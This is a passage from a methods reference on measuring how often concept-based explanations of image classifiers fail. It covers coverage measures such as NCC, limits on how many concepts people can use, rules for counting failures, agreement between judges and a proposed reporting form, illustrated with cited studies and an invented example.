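NCC is the average of n over all images and classes. The researchers set τ to 0.95, so an NCC of 5 means that an image needs five concepts on average to account for at least 95% of the contributions. NCC can be low even if a class has 20 concepts in total, as long as each image needs only a few.

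If τ is 1, NCC equals NEC as long as no concept score is exactly zero. DN-CBM doesn't meet this condition because its ReLU sets many activations to zero. Its NCC could therefore be much lower than its NEC.

The table compares the two limits for the model built by De Santis and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts used at NEC 5 | Concepts used at NCC 5 | Accuracy at NEC 5 | Accuracy at NCC 5 |
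|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 253 | 271 | 72.5% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 29 | 47 | 69.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,343 | 2,572 | 71.2% | 72.2% |

The change made the most difference for skin lesions, where an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 concepts. Part of the accuracy gain may come from NCC being a looser limit, since it ignores the last 5% of contributions.

NCC is an average, so some decisions will need many more than five concepts. It also covers every class, including those the model did not predict. A researcher studying what users see should calculate it for the predicted class only, which De Santis and colleagues mention as an option, and report how much it varies between images.

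A model can have a low NCC, and so give very short explanations, even when its concepts are meaningless. When De Santis and colleagues gave VLG-CBM random words as concepts for birds, it almost matched the original network's accuracy with an NCC of about 1.5.

### How many concepts can people use?

Long lists of concepts cover more of the decision, but people find them harder to check. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Different groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or example images instead of concepts. Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts were present in each photograph. The study software used these answers to calculate a score for each of four classes, and participants then guessed which class the model had predicted.

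| Concepts | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

People who saw example images guessed correctly 60.0% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds per image. Results varied widely between participants, so little can be concluded from the small differences in correct guesses. The study also used only photographs for which the explanation, given correct concept labels, produced the same prediction as the model. People would probably do worse with explanations that don't always match the model.

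The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of a separate question about preferences. Participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model's predictions and chose the length they preferred. Eighty-two percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. But recognition had already fallen between 8 and 16 concepts, so people start to have trouble well before 32.

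People missed more than a quarter of the concepts in the photograph even with a list of eight. In an evaluation, each miss would make a visible concept look absent. Judges deciding whether concepts are present should therefore see a few at a time, and more than one person should check each concept.

### Concepts that count against the class

A list of the largest positive contributions leaves out everything that counted against the predicted class. Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of "bedroom" with 37 concepts, 23 of which have negative weights. Its five largest weights, ignoring signs, belong to "bed" (4.2), "coffee table" (−1.5), "sky" (1.3), "sofa" (−1.3) and "drinking glass" (−1.0). A list of the five largest positive weights would leave out "coffee table", "sofa" and "drinking glass" and include "windowpane", "blind" and "fan" instead.

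Negative contributions are most useful when another class scored almost as high as the predicted one. If a photograph of a bedroom also contains a sofa, the sofa's negative contribution helps explain why the model was unsure. Judges need to see whether a contribution is positive or negative, because "sofa" makes sense as evidence against "bedroom" but looks odd as evidence for it.

A missing concept can also count in favour of a class, because a negative score multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a great grey shrike, a grey, black and white bird. A modified VLG-CBM identified the bird correctly, and four of the five main reasons for its prediction were absences: "NOT red shoulders", "NOT stocky body", "NOT large black spider" and "NOT small blue green body".

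For such entries, the judge has to check that the concept is absent. That is too easy a test for the spider, which is missing from almost every photograph of a bird. The judge should also ask whether the absence helps to distinguish the class. The absence of red shoulders does, because it rules out some other birds. (Strictly speaking, "NOT" means that the concept's score is below average, because the researchers shift each concept's scores so that they average zero. A concept can score below average and still be visible.)

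### What rescaling hides

Karadag and colleagues took the five largest contributions to the predicted class and rescaled them to add up to one. They then removed any below 0.01, to get rid of concepts that were barely active. Applied to the invented football-field list, this gives:

| Concept | Contribution | Share of the logit | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| nfl | 2.4 | 32% | 0.40 |
| stadium | 1.5 | 20% | 0.25 |
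| soccer | 0.9 | 12% | 0.15 |
| crowd | 0.7 | 9% | 0.12 |
| districts | 0.5 | 7% | 0.08 |

The rescaled values make models with different ranges of logits easier to compare, but they don't show how much of the decision the listed concepts cover. If the logit were 20 instead of 7.5, the five concepts would cover only 30% of it, yet their rescaled values would be the same. A judge couldn't tell that most of the decision depended on concepts missing from the list.

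The cut-off has little effect on how much of the decision the judge sees, since it removes less than 1% of the five concepts' total each time. It can still change the verdict by removing an odd word that would have made the judge less favourable. Read literally, the cut-off also removes every negative contribution, because all negative numbers are below 0.01.

An extra line for the combined contribution of all the other concepts, like the one De Santis and colleagues use, would show how much the listed concepts leave out. But large positive and negative contributions can cancel out in a single sum. If the other concepts add 3.0 and subtract 2.9, the line shows only 0.1. Listing the positive and negative totals separately would avoid this.

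## How should the failures be counted?

After judges decide which of the listed concepts fail, a researcher has to turn their verdicts into a failure rate. Several reasonable rules for doing this can give very different rates for the same verdicts.

### Five rules, one list

In the invented football-field list, "soccer" contributes 0.9 and "districts" 0.5. The five listed concepts contribute 6.0 in total, and the whole logit is 7.5. The table shows the failure rate if judges reject only "districts" and if they reject both concepts.

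| Rule | "Districts" fails | "Soccer" fails too | Question the rate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of concepts that fail | 20% | 40% | How likely is a listed concept to fail? |
| Share of images with at least one failure | 100% | 100% | How often does a user see something odd? |
| Share of images where most concepts fail | 0% | 0% | How often is a list mostly useless? |
| Failed share of the displayed contribution | 8.3% | 23.3% | How much of the listed evidence makes no sense? |
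| Failed share of the logit | 6.7% | 18.7% | How much of the class score comes from concepts that judges rejected? |

The last figure is low partly because nobody judged the unlisted concepts, which contribute a net 1.5 to the logit. Some of those may fail too.

Weighting by contribution distinguishes failures that a plain count counts equally. If "nfl", which contributes 2.4, failed instead of "districts", one concept in five would still fail, but the failed share of the displayed contribution would be 40%. Weighting suits a developer who wants to know how much the bad concepts contribute to the model's decision. It suits a study of readers only if they see the numbers, because someone who sees only the five words can't tell that "districts" contributes least. When a list includes negative contributions, the researcher should weight by absolute values, because otherwise positive and negative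 values cancel in the total and the failed share can exceed 100%.

### Which verdicts go into the average

The share of concepts that fail depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one explanation lists a single concept, which makes sense, and another lists nine, of which six fail. Pooling all ten concepts gives a failure rate of 60%, while averaging the two explanations' rates gives 33%. The two methods give the same rate when every list has the same length, but some researchers drop weak concepts, which makes the lengths unequal.

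Explanations with no concepts need a scoring rule too. Panousis and Marcos calculate precision for each image, then average over images, and they give an image with no active concepts a precision of zero. They argue that leaving such images out would inflate the average. This is a sensible default, since a model could otherwise improve its score by activating no concepts on hard images. But a zero can then mean either that the concepts were wrong or that there were none, so the number of empty explanations should be reported separately.

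Their results also show why inactive concepts don't belong in the count. Most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one bird, and a model gets those right by marking them inactive. Two of their bird classifiers agreed with the human labels on 88.2% and 89.1% of all attributes, so they look equally good. But of the attributes each model marked as active, only 18.1% were right in the first and 44.4% in the second.

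### How list length drives the image rate

If each concept fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a list of n concepts contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Concepts in the list | 5% of concepts fail | 10% of concepts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 65.1% |

A model can therefore halve its image rate by showing shorter lists, without improving any concept. Such rates are comparable only between lists of equal length.

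The share of images with at least one failure is lower when failures cluster in the same images. Suppose 100 images have five concepts each, and 25 of the 500 concepts (5%) fail. If each failure is in a different image's list, 25% of the images have a failure. If the failures fill five lists completely, only 5% do. Clustering has the opposite effect on the share of images where most concepts fail, which rises from about 0.1% when failures are independent to 5% when they fill whole lists. Researchers could report how many images had no failures, one failure, two failures and so on, so that readers don't have to choose between these rules.

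### What published rates count

Published rates of failing explanations, as opposed to failing concepts, are hard to find. The nearest is a measure from Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They tested post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to a classifier that someone has already trained, on the bird photographs. For each image, they took the l most important concepts and calculated

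share present = (number of those concepts that the labels mark as present) / l

In one set of results, the top-ranked concept was present in the photograph 48.5% of the time, as were 46.8% of the top three concepts and 44.8% of the top five. So more than half of the listed concepts were absent, even at the top of the list. These results aren't quite local explanations, because they rank concepts by their weight for the class, which gives every photograph of a species the same list. The measure can also rank concepts by contribution, which would suit local explanations better.

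The average gives only a minimum for the share of images with at least one absent concept in their top five. If 55.2% of the top-five concepts are absent on average, at least 55.2% of the lists must contain an absent concept, because no list can be more than 100% absent. If absences were independent, the figure would be about 98%. Publishing the number of absent concepts for each image would show which figure is closer to the actual share.

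Other papers count different things. Yang and colleagues report the percentage of invalid concepts in a model's whole concept set, based on three annotations per concept. That rate gives a concept that never appears in an explanation the same weight as one that appears in every explanation. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), the paper behind the older model BotCL, asked 20 people to choose phrases for each concept from a fixed vocabulary or answer "None of them". It calls the share of answers other than "None of them" the concept discovery rate. Because this rate counts answers, a concept that half of the participants recognise contributes half a success.

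Gong and colleagues report average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. An average of 3.5 could come from equal numbers of 3s and 4s, or from equal numbers of 2s and 5s. If a rating of 2 or less counts as a failure, the failure rate is zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

Failure rates based on existing labels also count mistakes in the labels as failures. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used Broden, a collection of labelled images, to look for concepts that the network SigLIP couldn't recognise. The researchers inspected the worst cases by hand and found that the labels were wrong, not the network. They dropped 27 concepts and kept 143. Without that inspection, about one concept in six could have been counted as a SigLIP failure. They inspected only the worst performers, so the remaining labels may contain errors too.

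### Why 500 verdicts are not 500 independent ones

Suppose judges assess five concepts for each of 100 images and reject 85 of the 500, or 17%. Concepts for the same image also share a predicted class and often a judge, and some of their units may be near-duplicates, so if one concept fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same image, and m the number of verdicts per image. Correlation multiplies the variance of the overall rate by

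1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five verdicts per list and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 500 verdicts give as much information as 500 / 2.2, or about 227, independent ones. The margin of error on the 17% grows from about 3.3 percentage points to 4.9. If the verdicts in a list were always identical, the 500 would give only as much information as 100 independent ones, one per image.

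The researcher can calculate the share of failing concepts for each image and treat those 100 shares as the data. Their spread already reflects how failures cluster, so the researcher doesn't need to know the correlation in advance. For the same number of verdicts, it is better to judge more images and fewer concepts on each, although this leaves some of each image's concepts unjudged.

Karadag and colleagues' 900 comparisons have this kind of dependence. They come from 300 photographs, and each explanation appears in two of the three comparisons for its photograph, so one unusually poor explanation can decide two results.

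A study's design can also avoid some of the problem. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had multimodal models classify images from a few labelled examples and explain their answers. They tested only one new image with each set of examples, because results from several images tested with the same set would not be independent. They reused each set for four models and five kinds of prompt, so their 2,080 runs rest on 104 distinct sets. This is a good design for comparing models, since each gets the same images, but an overall rate across all the runs would be much less certain than one from 2,080 independent runs.

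### When one bad unit keeps coming back

Verdicts on two images are also linked when the same unit appears in both lists. If 25 of the 85 failures come from one misnamed unit, users see 25 failures, but a developer can fix them all by correcting one name, which would lower the failure rate from 17% to 12%.

If the judges are mistaken about that unit, the rate also moves by five points, because they decide once whether its name is right and the researcher copies the verdict to all 25 appearances. A margin of error based on the 100 images doesn't account for this risk, so more judges should look at the units that appear most often. The researcher can also recalculate the rate many times with randomly drawn units, as well as randomly drawn images, to see how much it depends on a few units.

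The results should include both the number of failing appearances and the number of distinct failing units. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) has a related measure, prevalence, based on how often a concept is the most important one for images of a class. A developer could repair the failing units in order of prevalence. If an explanation lists five concepts, the count should cover all five, not just the first.

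### Judges who disagree or abstain

Suppose three judges see every concept in the invented study. The failure rate depends on how many of them must reject a concept before it counts as a failure.

| Judges who rejected the concept | Concepts |
|---|---|
| None | 360 |
| One | 55 |
| Two | 40 |
| All three | 45 |

By majority vote, 85 concepts fail (17%). Under a strict rule, where one rejection is enough, 140 fail (28%). Under a lenient rule, where all three judges must reject a concept, 45 fail (9%). Reporting all three figures shows how much the result depends on borderline cases. The strict and lenient rates depend on the size of the panel, just as the image rate depends on list length. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of good concepts at random, three judges will wrongly fail 14% of them under the strict rule, and five judges will wrongly fail 23%.

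Some judges won't be able to tell whether a concept makes sense. Suppose that for 15 of the 55 concepts with one rejection, another judge accepted the concept and the third answered "can't tell", so no answer has a majority. The failure rate is 17% if these 15 count as passes, 17.5% if they are left out, and 20% if they count as failures. The gap is small here, but it would be large for bird species or skin lesions, where many judges lack the knowledge to answer.

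When a judge abstains by answering "none" to a question about a unit's theme, that is evidence that the unit has no theme, and De Santis and colleagues counted it as a wrong answer. An answer like "I don't know what a chevelle is" mostly reflects what the judge knows. The form should offer the two as separate answers.

Dropping contested items makes people's judgments look clearer than they were. When Karadag and colleagues tested their model judges against people, they left out the 109 comparisons that had no majority answer to test against. Their result therefore describes how the models do on only the 88% of comparisons that had one.

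Raw agreement between judges is a poor guide to reliability when most concepts pass, because two careless judges who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa measures how far judges' observed agreement exceeds the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same answer about the same concept. To get chance agreement, the researcher squares each answer's share of all the votes and adds up the squares.

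If every vote not mentioned above is an acceptance, 1,295 of the 1,500 pairs in the invented study agree, or 86.3%. Judges accepted 81% of the time, rejected 18% and abstained 1%, so chance agreement is 0.81² + 0.18² + 0.01² = 68.9%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.863 − 0.689) / (1 − 0.689) = 0.56, a more modest result than the raw 86%.

The people in Karadag and colleagues' study agreed about half the time. If they chose the first and second explanation equally often, kappa is between 0.21 and 0.25, depending on how many of the outvoted judges chose a tie. A low kappa doesn't show which judges were wrong, or whether the question had a right answer.

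### Random concepts as a control

Three judges can agree perfectly and all be too generous. To find out, the researcher can slip in concepts that should fail and see how many the judges accept. Each question about a concept needs its own kind of control:

- For the theme of a unit, show images drawn from many different units.
- For the name, swap the names of two units.
- For presence in the image, take a concept from another image's explanation.
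- For relation to the label, pair the concept with another class.

Judges shouldn't know which items are controls, and the controls shouldn't be too easy. A concept from an explanation of a kitchen is easy to reject for a football field, so one from a baseball field is a better test. Some random controls will fit by chance, since "grass" suits both fields, so the researcher has to check the controls that judges accepted by hand and remove any that fit.

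Concepts known to be good, for example ones that several experts have approved, measure the opposite error. If judges treat the real bad concepts like the random ones and the real good concepts like the approved ones, then

share of good concepts = (acceptance of real concepts − acceptance of random ones) / (acceptance of approved ones − acceptance of random ones)

Suppose judges accept 80% of the real concepts, 20% of the random ones and 95% of the approved ones. The estimate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%, so the two kinds of error cancel. If they had accepted 40% of the random concepts, the estimate would fall to 0.40 / 0.55 = 73%. The correction assumes that judges accept the model's wrong concepts as often as random ones, which probably makes the model look better than it is. A concept the model wrongly activated, like "canoeing" for a lagoon, is easier to believe than a random one, so judges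 will miss more of the real failures than the correction allows for.

These controls test the judges, whereas the random concept layers of Srivastava and colleagues test a classifier's concepts.

### One total or four tallies?

A concept can fail because its unit is unintelligible, its name is wrong, it is absent from the image, or it is unrelated to the label. A single total doesn't show which of these happened. Two models could each fail on 17% of concepts, one mostly because of wrong names, which a larger vocabulary might fix, and the other because its units respond to things that aren't in the image. Someone choosing between the models, or trying to repair either, needs a separate figure for each kind of failure.

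Separate questions also catch faults that people wouldn't mention unprompted. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), people rated an AI system whose concepts were sets of image snippets, then gave reasons for their ratings. Only 7.2% of the written reasons mentioned that a concept didn't match the image closely, and 4.2% that a concept's snippets differed too much from one another. Because people wrote what came to mind, these figures don't measure how many would have noticed the same faults if asked directly.

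Keeping separate tallies has drawbacks. Small tallies are imprecise: ten unrelated concepts out of 500 is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%, even if the verdicts are independent. Judges may agree that "districts" is wrong but disagree about why. Some questions are also harder to answer reliably than others. Three researchers rated 192 explanations to check the model judge that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used. The judge's scores had a correlation above 0.60 with the researchers' average for only six of the nine qualities. An author with four tallies can also highlight the lowest.

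The Clarity metric of Panousis and Marcos suggests a different case for a single number, because it doesn't let success in one quality make up for failure in another. The same reasoning applies to the four ways a concept can fail, since a clear theme doesn't make up for a wrong name. This rules out averaging the four results, but they can still be reported separately. A total that counts a concept as failed if it fails on any question already gives no credit for passing the others.

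It is better to report the four tallies and derive the total from them. Counting each failing concept only under the first question it fails, in the order of theme, name, presence and relation, makes the tallies add up to the total. The later tallies then cover only concepts that passed the earlier questions. A unit with no theme is never checked for a wrong name, so a low count of wrong names could mean that many units had no theme. Reporting how many concepts were checked on each question avoids that misreading.

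### A form for reporting

The form below is this reference's proposal, not an established standard. It uses the invented study of 100 random images with five concepts each.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Images and list | 100 random test images; five largest contributions, covering 75% of the logit on average |
| Concepts that fail, by majority of three judges | 85 of 500 (17%; 95% interval 12% to 22%, based on per-image shares) |
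| First question failed | Theme 15 of 500, name 40 of 485, presence 20 of 445, relation 10 of 425 |
| Images with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 failures | 56, 23, 9, 6, 4 and 2 |
| Images with at least one failure | 44% |
| Images where most concepts fail | 12% |
| Failed share of contribution | 12% of the displayed total, 9% of the logit |
| Correct and incorrect predictions | 14% of concepts fail on 80 correct predictions, 29% on 20 incorrect ones |
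| Distinct units | 30 of 180 fail at least once; one unit causes 25 of the 85 failures |
| Strict and lenient rates | 28% if one rejection is enough, 9% if all three judges must reject |
| No majority | 15 concepts, counted as passes; 20% fail if counted as failures |
| Agreement | 86% of pairs, kappa 0.56 |
| Controls | Judges accepted 20% of random concepts and 95% of approved ones |
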